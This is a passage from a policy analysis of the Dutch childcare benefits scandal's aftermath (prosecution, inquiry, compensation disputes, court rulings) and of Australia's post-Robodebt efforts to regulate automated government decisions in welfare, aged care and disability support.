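But most of the cabinet lost little by resigning. They left two months before an election that would have ended their term anyway, and many of them returned to office. Wopke Hoekstra, the finance minister since 2017, became foreign minister. The election result is only weak evidence that voters did not care about the affair, since the pandemic dominated the campaign and nobody could vote on the scandal alone. But it does suggest that a public can expect a government to resign over a failure and still re-elect its leader.

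### The decision not to prosecute

In May 2020 the finance ministry reported its own tax authority to the public prosecution service. It named discrimination in the exercise of an office and *knevelarij* as possible offences. *Knevelarij* is a form of extortion in which an official demands money knowing that the person does not owe it.

On 7 January 2021, a week before the cabinet fell, prosecutors announced they would not open a criminal investigation. They could not prosecute the tax authority itself, because the Dutch supreme court has long held that the central state is immune from prosecution. The reasoning is that ministers answer to parliament for what the state does, and that a fine would only move public money from one account to another.

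Individual officials do not have the same immunity as the state, but the prosecutors saw no sufficient indication that any of them had committed either offence. They attributed the affair to policy, management and law, and thought politicians and administrators should answer for these outside the criminal courts.

The extortion offence depends on what the official knew, and the courts' rulings probably protected the officials. Until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the strict reading. It would be very hard to prove that an official knew a debt was false when judges were upholding debts of the same kind. Proving dishonesty was similarly difficult with the Australian officials, although the tribunal there had been ruling against the department.

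The constitution gives ministers separate protection, because only the government or the House of Representatives can order their prosecution for offences committed in office. Such cases go straight to the supreme court. In January 2021 a group of parents filed a criminal complaint against five current and former ministers and state secretaries, but it did not lead to a prosecution.

Officials mostly faced questioning under oath, transfers and reorganisation instead of formal penalties. Jaap Uijlenbroek, the head of the tax authority, left his post in January 2020, when the finance minister split the benefits branch from the rest of the organisation. The Netherlands had no equivalent of the Australian disciplinary inquiry. In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority another €3.7 million, this time over the FSV blacklist, and that fine was also paid with public money.

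The civil courts went further in holding the state liable. According to a 2023 answer to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the district court of Overijssel found that the state had acted unlawfully towards a family in its childcare benefit decisions. The government disagreed with part of the reasoning and preferred that of a court in Rotterdam. It chose not to appeal because it did not want to face a victim in court, but it reserved the right to use the same defence in later cases.

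### The second inquiry

The House followed the interrogation with a full parliamentary inquiry, its most powerful instrument. The inquiry had a much wider mandate than the interrogation, which had asked what ministers knew about one benefit. The committee examined some three decades of policy on fraud and public services, including social assistance and unemployment benefits. Victims, officials and politicians, including Rutte, testified at public hearings in the autumn of 2023. The committee, chaired by the Socialist MP Michiel van Nispen, published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), on 26 February 2024.

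The committee again found fault with government, parliament and the courts. It described a pattern in which a fraud case reached the news, MPs from nearly every party demanded action, and the cabinet responded with a stricter law that also caught people who had made mistakes. A 2013 law on social security fraud, for example, allowed fines of up to the full amount a person had wrongly received. Officials enforced these rules without asking how they affected people, and judges deferred to the legislature. The committee warned that this could happen again because much of the legislation and many of the attitudes remained.

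Hardly any of this depended on software. At each stage, someone had the power to decide differently. A minister could have proposed a hardship clause, MPs could have added one, and a judge could have read the law more leniently, as the Council of State eventually did. The inquiry is good evidence that putting people in charge does not protect the public when they all want the same harsh result.

### The compensation programme

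The cabinet apologised to parents and set up a compensation programme in 2020. The district court Rechtbank Midden-Nederland (2025) later described the harm as more than financial. The tax authority had branded the parents as fraudsters, which had damaged their sense of justice.

The programme is best known for its minimum payment. On 22 December 2020, five days after the first parliamentary report, the cabinet promised every recognised victim at least €30,000 so that people would not have to wait for a full calculation of their losses. The usual estimate at the time was about 26,000 affected parents. By the deadline at the end of 2023, about 69,000 people had applied, and the programme recognised over 43,000 of them, according to the Rijksoverheid government announcement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*.

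A parent first goes through an "integral assessment", where the programme decides whether the tax authority harmed her and by how much. If so, she gets back what the authority wrongly took, plus compensation for material and emotional harm, with a minimum of €30,000. The government cancels her public debts and deals with her private ones. Her municipality can help with housing, work or health, and she can get a lawyer for free. All recognised parents have now had this assessment. They received just over €40,000 on average, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*.

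These sums are far larger than the payments under the second Robodebt settlement, but a flat minimum compensates people very unequally relative to their losses. Someone who had to repay €1,500 and soon got it back receives €30,000. The standard amounts may fall far short for a parent who lost a house and a job over a €60,000 debt, and she must then claim for "additional damage". About 19,000 parents had done so by early 2026, and the government had compensated about 3,300 of them. Another 7,400 or so had objections pending against their integral assessments.

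Parents claiming for additional damage originally went to the Commissie Werkelijke Schade, a committee that examined each parent's actual losses. About 9,000 parents were waiting for it, and at its pace the last of them would have waited 15 years. The government therefore asked them to switch to one of two faster routes, which use standard amounts for particular kinds of loss and end in a settlement. A foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, runs one, and the government runs the other, MijnHerstel, which opened in December 2025. Parents with high medical costs or a lasting loss of income can still ask for an individual calculation afterwards, but officials then look more closely at what caused the loss and may arrive at a lower amount.

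The government has also begun to distinguish between small and large cases. Under a policy set out in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, parents using the standard routes have to provide further evidence of additional damage, which is not presumed, if they repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years or if the authority quickly corrected the recovery.

The programme had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the government's answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. That is nearly €158,000 per recognised parent, almost four times the average payment after the integral assessment. The difference presumably covered additional damage, debts, payments to children and former partners, municipal help and running costs.

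### Deadlines and penalties

In February 2026 the government repeated its aim of compensating all parents financially by the end of 2027, in a letter published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications. It had adopted much of the advice of a committee on speeding up compensation, led by Van Dam, who chaired the 2020 interrogation. To meet the target, the programme would have had to settle more than 700 additional-damage claims a month from then on, after taking years to settle the first 3,300.

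By September the state secretary was saying the target was at risk. But her letter that month, in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), reported that settlements through MijnHerstel had sped up.

Parents who wait too long can ask a court to set a deadline, with a penalty for each day the government misses it. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that this no longer worked and stopped imposing the penalties. It found that decisions on actual damage had stalled completely and that the benefits service was ignoring court deadlines on a large scale, despite paying very high penalties. Joop's *De Raad van State beschermde de overheid. De rechtbank trekt een grens* (2026), an opinion article, reports that the court set the penalties at zero for a year and expected the backlog to take about 18 years to clear.

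The Blik op nieuws article *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that the district court of Midden-Nederland refused to follow this ruling. The court argued that the law does not let a judge leave out the penalty, and that without one a parent cannot enforce a judgment against the state. In three cases it gave the service 66 weeks on top of the statutory 52, after which it would owe a penalty of €50 a day, up to €15,000. The court acknowledged that defying the highest judges was exceptional, but pointed out that the Council of State had itself called for more dissent among judges after the scandal.

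The Council of State may be right that penalties do not speed anything up, since the service appears to lack capacity rather than motive. But the Joop article fairly objects that the government got relief from the penalties because it was performing so badly, which a private debtor could not expect.

### The dispute over wrongly paid compensation

While some parents wait, others may have received compensation even though they were treated properly. The newspaper NRC put their number at 20,000 or more, a figure that Palmen disputes. According to a ministry note in Officiële bekendmakingen, NRC argued that the programme had compensated these parents because the tax authority supposedly stopped their benefits without warning, and that programme staff had objected from the beginning that this was not bias.

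The problem goes back to a decision in 2020. Donner's committee had studied the CAF cases, which officials handled individually and for which there was no central record of letters sent and received. The government assumed that records were just as poor for its mass mailings, in which software produced and sent many of the letters. If a parent said she had never received a request for documents, and no letter turned up in her file, the programme counted her as a victim.

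The assumption was wrong. The automated mass mailings did have a register of requests, reminders and replies, which was better evidence than the human process had left. The government's auditors examined the register, and parliament received their findings in February 2026.

A judgment of 24 June 2026 shows how much could depend on the register. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, a summary of NRC's reporting, describes a mother who had to repay tens of thousands of euros for 2006 to 2009. For two of those years she could not show that her children had attended childcare at all. She did not object at the time and repaid the money over eight years. The programme later recognised her as a victim. By March 2025 it had agreed to pay her €430,250, and the father received over €260,000. Including payments to three children, the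 family's total was €718,250.

Two of the children then sued for more, and the state used the register in its defence. The district court of Midden-Nederland found that the tax authority had repeatedly asked for evidence and had been entitled to reclaim the benefit when it received none. The children's lawyer, Cyriel Spiertz, called this reasoning too simple and expected to appeal.

Critics in parliament concluded that the state had paid the family without grounds and could have avoided many such payments by listening to its staff. Eerenberg (2026), a state secretary at the finance ministry, rejected both conclusions in his answers to MPs. He argued that the register shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied, and that a parent may also have been a victim on other grounds. Like Palmen, he ruled out reassessing everyone, which he considered unworkable and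 very distressing for parents. He pointed out that the civil court had ruled on whether the state acted unlawfully, and that only an administrative court can decide whether someone qualifies as a victim under the programme.

His argument about replies is stronger than it may look. The register records only the replies that staff entered, and the ministry has admitted that the tax authority sometimes lost documents. A letter proves only that officials asked, not that it was reasonable to reclaim a whole year's benefit when no answer came, sometimes without a reminder.

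Eerenberg is less convincing on the missed warnings. He acknowledged that before 2024 staff had repeatedly told managers that the policy was too generous and that so many letters were unlikely to have gone missing. Each time, managers judged the warning by the existing policy and left it in place. A concrete report about the register arrived in the summer of 2024, but the settlement with the mother followed in March 2025, while the government was still having the register checked. The organisation was created to repair the damage from an ignored memo, and it ignored its own staff in much the same way, although most of this happened before Palmen took charge.

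Nobody knows how many payments were wrong. Eerenberg reported that about 34,000 parents, more than three-quarters of all recognised victims, qualified for at least one year because of institutional bias. Without going through the files by hand, he could not say how many of them had been part of the mass mailings. By the end of June 2026 the state had used the register in eight civil cases, and each time it had found letters to a parent whom the programme had compensated for not receiving any. These eight cases are suggestive but not a fair sample, since the state's lawyers had little reason to bring up the register when it showed no letters.

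The government now checks the register for new applications, objections and court cases, and has promised never to reclaim compensation. That promise is defensible, because demanding hundreds of thousands of euros back from families who had applied honestly under the state's own rules would look a lot like the original scandal. Eerenberg called the 2020 rule a political choice with broad support in parliament, so here too it is hard to name one person who should answer for it.

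### The children's case in The Hague

On 25 November 2026 the district court of The Hague held the state liable to three children of a recognised victim. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains the court's reasoning.

Their mother had received childcare benefit for more than a decade. For 2007 and every year from 2011 to 2017, the tax authority reclaimed large amounts, withheld them, or deducted them from her other benefits, such as those for rent and healthcare. The total was more than €200,000, part of which the authority was entitled to reclaim, according to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. This article, from the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, gives the most detail about the family. From 2017 the state also seized part of her wages, leaving her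 €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She lost her home twice. She later received €197,092 in compensation and said all of it went on debts.

The children had received €8,000, €8,000 and €6,000 under a separate scheme that pays victims' children a fixed amount based on age, from €2,000 for the youngest to €10,000 for adults. The state had accepted liability to their mother but argued that it owed the children nothing more, because only she had applied for the benefit.

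The court partly agreed with the state. Under Dutch law, someone who breaks a rule is liable only to the people the rule is meant to protect, and only for the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The childcare benefit rules protect the applicant, so a breach did not give the children a claim.

The children won on a different ground, the state's unwritten duty of care. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, governments must consider children's interests in every decision that affects them. These children depended on the family's income, and the state could have foreseen how eight years of recoveries and deductions would affect it. Each deduction made the next debt harder to pay, and the court compared the result to a snowball. The state must compensate the children because it had given them too little attention.

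The court called the case exceptional because of the amounts and the number of years involved, and stressed that other victims' children cannot assume that the state is liable to them. It has not set the amount of compensation. Van Arendonk (2026) reports in *Rechter oordeelt* that this will be difficult because there are signs that other problems in the family also harmed the children. The ruling is interim, and the state can normally appeal only after a final judgment. The court urged both sides to settle before then.

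The June and November cases had different outcomes mainly because of how the mothers had been treated. In the June case, the court did not find that the tax authority had treated the mother unlawfully, so the children's claims had little basis. In the November case, nobody disputed that the mother had been treated unlawfully, and the court had to decide how far the state's responsibility extended beyond her.

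For now, the Hague judgment binds only the parties to the case. If other courts follow it, officials who reclaim large sums from a parent over many years will have to consider people not named on the application. An automatic deduction from the parent's other benefits would not meet that duty unless someone had first looked at the household. The MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the state secretary about the judgment on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

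## Australia's plans for a law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission made two recommendations about future automated decisions, and the Australian government accepted both. By November 2026, the government had not published a draft law.

### What the government agreed to

The first recommendation was for a consistent legal framework, with a clear way for affected people to seek review. Under it, as the legal publisher Mondaq notes, departments would disclose on their websites that they used automated decision-making and explain in plain language how it worked. They would also open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

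Robodebt suggests that publication may not be enough. Critics outside government understood income averaging by early 2017, but the department kept using it for almost three more years. Holmes's second recommendation partly addressed this weakness by asking the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated systems, including their fairness and usability.

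The government accepted both recommendations in its formal response of November 2023. But both were only to "consider" a change, so accepting them did not commit the government to passing a law or creating a body. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, has described the commitment more strongly. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), she told parliament that the government had agreed to introduce the framework and establish the body, and had done neither. She is right that neither exists, though the government can still say it is considering them.

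### A framework without a date

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from 2024 until January 2025. A year later it was still developing a framework, according to iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use*.

On 20 July 2026 the government announced that the attorney-general would lead work on a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes this as one of five priorities for AI safety, alongside measures on consumer protection, workplaces, personal data and product design. The announcement gave more political weight to work already under way, but it settled very little. The government had not decided which systems the rules would cover or whether they would bind contractors, according to a Russian technology news article, *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»*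 (2026). It had also not decided what explanations people would receive, how they would appeal or who would enforce the rules. The department had finished consulting 18 months earlier, so it might have been expected to have some answers.

In September a spokesperson for Michelle Rowland, the attorney-general, told the AAP news agency that the department was still consulting to make the framework "appropriate, effective, and durable". CathNews, a Catholic news service, added in its summary of the AAP report that the government was working on its own bill. In early November the department had not yet announced when it would release a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a report by the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức.

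Privacy law has moved faster. On 31 August, six weeks after the July announcement, Rowland released draft legislation that would, among other changes, give people a right to have their personal information erased (Attorney-General's Department, *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age*, 2026). That reform had a long head start, because the government began reviewing the Privacy Act in 2020, but it suggests that the department can draft complicated legislation about technology when ministers want it.

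### The rules that apply in the meantime

Without a general law, parliament authorises automation one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, sets out its standard approach in *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). A bill typically treats the program's decision as that of a nominated person, usually the minister or someone senior such as the department's secretary. If the agency is a separate legal entity, the bill can nominate the agency instead.

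Section 6A, the social security provision already in force during Robodebt, takes the same approach. Both are limited because the nominated person may know nothing about the case. When the nominee is the agency, the law does not identify an individual.

The drafters now expect new provisions on automated decision-making to include transparency requirements and safeguards. In November 2025 the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) called it "good practice" to require whoever controls a system to notify each person it makes a decision about. It also advised agencies to consider not automating some functions, such as reviewing other decisions. This advice could improve new laws, but it doesn't change the many older provisions that already allow automation, and ministers might not follow it. In January 2026 iTnews reported that a parliamentary committee was worried about ministers automating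 biosecurity and migration decisions with little public justification.

Two government-wide documents fill some of the gaps. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has published a guide to good practice in automated decision-making since 2007 and updated it in March 2025, but agencies do not have to follow it. The government's policy on the responsible use of AI, last revised in December 2025, is mandatory and requires agencies to assess the impact of AI tools before using them, keep an internal register and name an accountable official for each use.

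That last requirement is close to the human responsibility norm, but it applies only to AI. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, points out that most ADM, including Robodebt, does not use AI. A department could therefore comply with the AI policy and still run another averaging scheme without naming anyone as accountable for it. Chaney also cites research suggesting that some agencies do not comply even where the policy applies.

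### What agencies tell the public

In October 2025 the office of Elizabeth Tydd, the Information Commissioner, looked for evidence of automated decision-making on the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to use it. The Freedom of Information Act already requires agencies to publish details of their decision-making powers and the rules they rely on. Tydd's office published the results in January 2026. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four agencies disclosed that they used automated decision-making: the tax office, the health department, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and Services Australia, which had run Robodebt.

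Nine other agencies mentioned ADM without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. The office found evidence elsewhere that two of these 19 used it. None of the 23 had published a policy on ADM, so the office did not rate any as an example of "better practice". It did praise some individual features. Veterans' Affairs, for instance, listed the services in which it might use ADM and the legislation that allowed it.

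The study is good evidence that people usually cannot find out from an agency's website whether software is making decisions about them. People who do not know this are less likely to suspect a systematic error. The study does not show that 19 agencies were concealing automated systems, since some may have had the power to automate and not used it. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a summary on her website, wrongly describes all 23 agencies as users of automated decision-making.

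One of the study's examples shows how an accurate statement can mislead. A regulator said it did not use AI without human oversight, but its online portal calculated fees automatically, according to an official document explaining the relevant rules. The statement was accurate because a fee calculator is not AI, but many readers would have assumed that a person checked the fees.

Tydd recommended that agencies disclose every kind of ADM they use, from simple calculators to machine learning. She also asked them to list the decisions involved, with examples, and to publish the principles they follow. Her office planned to add ADM to its freedom of information guidelines during 2026.

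### The disclosure duty in the Privacy Act

A new legal duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. Parliament added it to the Privacy Act in 2024, and it binds federal agencies as well as the private organisations that the Act covers, which are mainly businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million. Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* sets out the three conditions for it to apply:

- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
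- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, for better or worse.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation must then disclose in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds of decisions they contribute to.

The duty covers a lot of software. Fiona Chan, a commentator on the reform, notes that it depends on what a system does, so it could include an old spreadsheet macro that has been determining outcomes for years. It can also cover a risk score that an official uses to reach a decision. *Transparency in automated decision-making*, a guide by the law firm Hamilton Locke, says an effect may be more significant when the person is vulnerable, for example because of financial difficulty. Most decisions to stop a welfare payment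 or raise a debt would probably qualify.

Several key terms are unclear. In May 2026 the privacy regulator asked for views on what "arranged for" and "substantially and directly related" mean, as IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026) reports. The regulator tested the terms on fictional cases, including one in which generative AI recommends whether someone is eligible for aged care. It planned to publish final guidance by September, which would leave organisations about three months to apply it.

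A privacy policy is a general document, and the new duty does not require an agency to tell a person that a program decided her case or to explain the result. Chan adds that the duty gives people no right to human review. Organisations can also leave commercially confidential information about their systems out of the policy, which could matter when a government buys software from a private supplier.

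If the duty had applied in 2016, the Department of Human Services would have had to disclose that its software used income data to help decide whether people owed debts. It might not have had to disclose that the software averaged this income, which was the unlawful step. A similar duty might have helped more in the Netherlands, where the tax authority would probably have had to list nationality among the data its risk classification model used. Journalists could then have asked why, but parents selected by the model would still not have learned the reasons for their scores.

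### Kate Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, and Monique Ryan, another independent MP, seconded it. The bill would regulate automation that other laws allow, without giving agencies any new power to automate. *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, has a machine-written summary of the main provisions. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions and, with some exceptions, could not automate discretionary judgements. They would have to notify people affected by an automated decision and give them a meaningful explanation. For high-risk uses, a person would have to be able to override the system.

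Chaney's policy paper of March 2026 gives more detail about what she intended, although the bill may differ from it. She suggested that a use could be high-risk if it significantly affected someone's rights, for example by cancelling a welfare payment, if the decision was complex, or if people had little oversight of the system. For high-risk uses, an official would have to check the output and be free to change it, and a named person would be accountable for how the system worked. An explanation would give reasons in plain English, with a technical account on request. She accepted that some AI tools could not meet this standard and suggested that using them might be unlawful.

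She also wanted people affected by high-risk decisions to have a quick review inside the agency, followed by an external one. The external reviewer would need the power to make the decision again by hand. Otherwise, after a person won a review, the agency might just enter their details into the same program and get the same result.

This goes further than the Royal Commission, where Holmes recommended a path to review. Chaney would also let an official override the system during the original decision. Her proposals cover all three parts of the human responsibility norm fairly directly, since an official could change a decision, would have to explain it and would answer for the system. It is less clear what would happen to an official who did these things badly.

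The power to override automated decisions would not have stopped Robodebt on its own, because officers who had already averaged incomes by hand on the department's instructions would have had little reason to override software that did the same. A ban on unlawful automation would not necessarily have stopped it either, because the scheme was already unlawful and officials had persuaded themselves otherwise. The bill's oversight provisions are therefore probably more important. They would create a public register of automated systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit those systems.

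Choosing the Ombudsman carries some risk, since officials misled that office about Robodebt in 2017. To avoid a repeat, its auditors would need to inspect the software themselves, as the Dutch privacy inspectors did. In the paper, Chaney recognises part of the problem and asks for the independent overseer to have adequate powers and resources.

Chaney supports her proposals with a survey that drew 761 responses from her constituency, Curtin. More than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 85 per cent wanted human oversight of every decision. The results are weak evidence of what Australians in general think, because constituents who choose to answer a survey on this subject are likely to be more concerned about it than most people. One respondent wrote that no Australian would be comfortable with automated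 decision-making in government until someone had faced prosecution over Robodebt.

The bill reached its second reading on the day Chaney introduced it, and OPAX had recorded no further stage by late November. According to CathNews, the government was unlikely to support the bill, and bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support. Four of the five other bills OPAX lists for Chaney have dropped off the parliamentary agenda.

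### The arguments over waiting

On 5 November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, published a report called *Computer Says No*. According to Tin Tức, the centre warned that the government could repeat Robodebt if it kept using algorithms in official decisions without proper oversight. The centre made eight recommendations, including compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems, and an independent body with power to inspect and investigate them. Catherine Williams, its executive director, warned that people might not know whether an algorithm had made a decision about their rights. The centre and Chaney largely agree on what is missing, but the centre wants a new oversight body, while Chaney would use the Ombudsman.

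The government has made only a brief public case for taking longer, with Rowland's spokesperson saying that it was committed to the safe and responsible use of ADM and to "timely and efficient services". A stronger argument is that one law would have to cover everything from Medicare rebates to complex assessments of disability, and safeguards that suit one use could be wasteful for another. If every automated payment came with a right to human review, officials could spend their time on trivial complaints while people with urgent cases waited. Chaney accepts that reviews could become a burden and would exempt some low-risk uses. A law that took years to prepare might also last longer than one that parliament passed in response to a scandal.

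Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, gives a different reason for caution about a quick law. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), he argues that recent reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but have neglected large-scale harm. He also thinks risk-based frameworks are poorly suited to welfare, a criticism that applies to Chaney's design and any similar government plan. A small deduction may look low-risk to an agency and still leave someone unable to pay the rent, and a small error does serious harm when it is repeated across hundreds of thousands of people.

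Carney questions whether the government would necessarily fix a flawed system once somebody exposed it. A notice or an explanation helps a person challenge a decision, but something must also oblige the agency to apply the result to everyone else. The department did not do this after the tribunal's Robodebt rulings. Carney therefore wants new regulatory bodies and active oversight as well as individual rights.

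None of this justifies going without general rules in the meantime. Parliament could require notice and a public register now and leave the harder questions about override and risk for later. Chaney responded to the delay by pointing to her bill and saying, "This can be done." Patricia Sparrow, the chief executive of the Council on the Ageing, objected to the government using automated systems for important decisions while promising to work out the rules later.

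Her objection has more force because the government went ahead with new systems while it prepared the framework. After the consultation closed, it introduced an aged care tool whose results assessors could not override, and proposed a disability law that would let computers make decisions involving judgement.

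## Later Australian systems in aged care, disability support and jobseeker penalties

The aged care tool and the disability law both came after the Royal Commission had reported, so they help show whether Robodebt changed how the government automates decisions. A third system, which stops payments to jobseekers who miss compulsory tasks, dates from 2018, when Robodebt was still running. It is weak evidence of how the government designs new systems, but it shows how officials corrected a fault when they already knew what had gone wrong with Robodebt.

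### Aged care funding

Support at Home, which began in November 2025, pays for nursing, cleaning, showering and other help for older people who live in their own homes. An assessor interviews each applicant about matters such as mobility, memory and daily tasks, and records the answers in a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Software then applies fixed rules to the answers and places the person in one of eight funding classes, which at launch ranged from about A$11,000 to about A$78,000 a year. A second algorithm determines how soon the person gets help.

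The assessor therefore controls the answers entered into the calculation but not the budget it produces. Suppose two women give the same answers about walking, washing and memory, but one has an illness that will probably leave her unable to stand within three months. An experienced assessor would see the difference, but if the questionnaire does not ask about it, or the rules give it little weight, both women get the same budget.

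The obstacle to an override was legal as well as technical. The Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribe the classification tools and requirements, and the senators who want assessors to have the final say have tried to amend the Aged Care Act to allow it. One advantage of a fixed classification is that two people with the same needs should get the same money whoever assesses them. With an override, the result could again depend on how sympathetic the assessor is or how persistent the family is.

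Complaints began soon after the tool became compulsory. iTnews reported that many people who sought reassessment because their health had deteriorated were assigned a lower level of support than before. The earlier assessments may have been too generous, so a lower level does not prove a mistake. But an assessor who was convinced that the new result was wrong could do nothing about it.

A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's results since November 2025. This number does not give an error rate, because some of those people were wrong to complain and others never complained at all. Comparing it with the roughly 390,000 people on ongoing packages in June 2026 would also be misleading, because many of them joined under the previous programme. Robodebt is a reason not to take much comfort from a low number of challenges. A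 review also helps only if the reviewer is allowed to choose a different class.

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office confirmed that it was investigating complaints about the department's use of the tool. The Senate, where the government has no majority, then passed a bill to amend the Act. Its main backers were Anne Ruston of the Liberal Party, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens and the independent David Pocock. The bill would require the tool and any similar one to "support, not replace, professional judgement" by the assessor. When iTnews reported on it in July, the bill had not passed the lower house, where the government has a large majority.

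The government made a smaller concession instead. According to The Medical Republic, Chaney told parliament in September that an "11th hour fix" now allowed changes, but only to results that were "clearly incorrect". Chaney was promoting her own bill at the time, so she had a reason to make the fix sound inadequate. If she described it accurately, it gives people much less than the Senate's bill would. An assessor who thinks a class is somewhat too low but defensible would have to leave it unchanged. The assessor would also struggle to show that a result is clearly incorrect without knowing how the software weighs the answers.

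In late November 2026 a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in its interim report on Support at Home, including an immediate change in the law to let a person override the algorithms at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This request suggests that the lower house had probably not yet passed the bill. Senators argued that both algorithms often underestimated what people needed. The department had recently introduced a priority mechanism for people with complex needs, and HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that officials were already reviewing it after criticism that it was too inflexible.

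Sam Rae, the minister who responded for the government, defended its spending on aged care, which he said had doubled to A$44 billion, and blamed providers for the slow delivery of services. More than 106,000 people were waiting in June for their approved level of help. An override would affect the level people are approved for but would not shorten the queue, so his reply did not address the case for one.

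During the tool's first months, nobody at the assessment could change the outcome, and an assessor could explain which answers she had recorded but not necessarily why they led to a particular budget. Political accountability worked better: within a year, complaints had reached the Ombudsman, senators from opposing parties had voted for an override, and the government had made some concessions. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the government stopped it. The comparison suggests that politicians and journalists now recognise this kind of problem sooner, although their attention came too late to influence the tool's design.

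### Disability support

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for equipment, therapy, personal care and other support for people with significant and permanent disabilities. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs the scheme and decides who qualifies and how much each person receives. These decisions involve more judgement than the Robodebt calculation did. For example, officials have had to consider whether a support is "reasonable and necessary" and whether it is good value compared with the alternatives, and careful people can disagree about both.

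The government's 2026 bill to amend the scheme deals with this by defining a new term, "evaluative determination", which covers a computer system exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

The third sounds odd but has a legal purpose. Many statutes allow an official to act only if she is "satisfied" that something is true. The 2018 *Pintarich* judgment cast doubt on whether a program's output is a decision when no person has gone through a mental process. The definition removes that doubt for the NDIS, because the law would treat the computer's result as though an official had considered the question and been satisfied.

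Until then, government guidance had been cautious. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decision-making, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), notes that the courts have not settled whether a human must personally exercise every discretion. The guide advises agencies to get independent external legal advice before automating discretions. The NDIS bill would reduce the need for such advice by changing the law.

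Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner who co-directs the Human Technology Institute, objected to the minister being able to automate decisions that usually depend on human judgement. He was especially worried about decisions affecting people's most basic rights, and wanted much better safeguards against incorrect or unlawful decisions. He also argued that an automated NDIS decision would be harder to review than one made by an official.

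His last point matters because a judgement about what is reasonable has no correct figure to check it against. A Robodebt recipient could prove the department wrong with payslips, since there was a correct figure for each fortnight. Someone challenging a judgement usually asks what the official considered and whether anything was overlooked. If the official considered nothing and a program applied a set of weights, the person has to dispute the weights, which they may never see.

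In December 2025 the NDIA said its new planning process would be fairer, more consistent and easier for participants. Cost is also a motive, as the government aims to reduce the scheme to about 600,000 participants by 2030, according to HeadTopics' *Government's own committee warns of harm to Australians with disabilities*. A formula suits that aim because ministers can adjust spending across the whole scheme by changing one rule, but a fault in that rule would affect everyone it covers.

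The NDIA's clearest public assurance is that "real people who are trained NDIS staff" will always approve plans. Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* cites an earlier Guardian report about an internal briefing, which suggested that computers would generate the plans and staff would be unable to amend them. Both accounts could be true, since staff could approve plans without having the power to override them. The assurance covers only plans, but Chaney told parliament that the government was also introducing automated tools to decide who is eligible.

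Katherine McAlister, the mother in the Dubbo article, cares for her son Harley, who is 26 and has juvenile Huntington's disease, an incurable condition that gradually affects movement and thinking. She petitioned parliament for human oversight of any cut to a participant's funding. She is also critical of the existing human decisions, saying that staff without medical training have repeatedly cut people's budgets. Her position fits the strong form of the human responsibility norm fairly well, since she still wants a person to check the result.

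The Australian Human Rights Commission called the two weeks allowed for consultation on the bill "wholly inadequate", and the government's own advisory committee of disability representatives concluded that the bill would materially harm participants. Parliament still passed it in August 2026. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that dozens of politicians were absent and that the vote took place amid denials about automation and the role of Palantir, an American data company. *Will the New NDIS Law Leave People Behind?* (Hay, 2026) was discussing the changes as law by 23 August.

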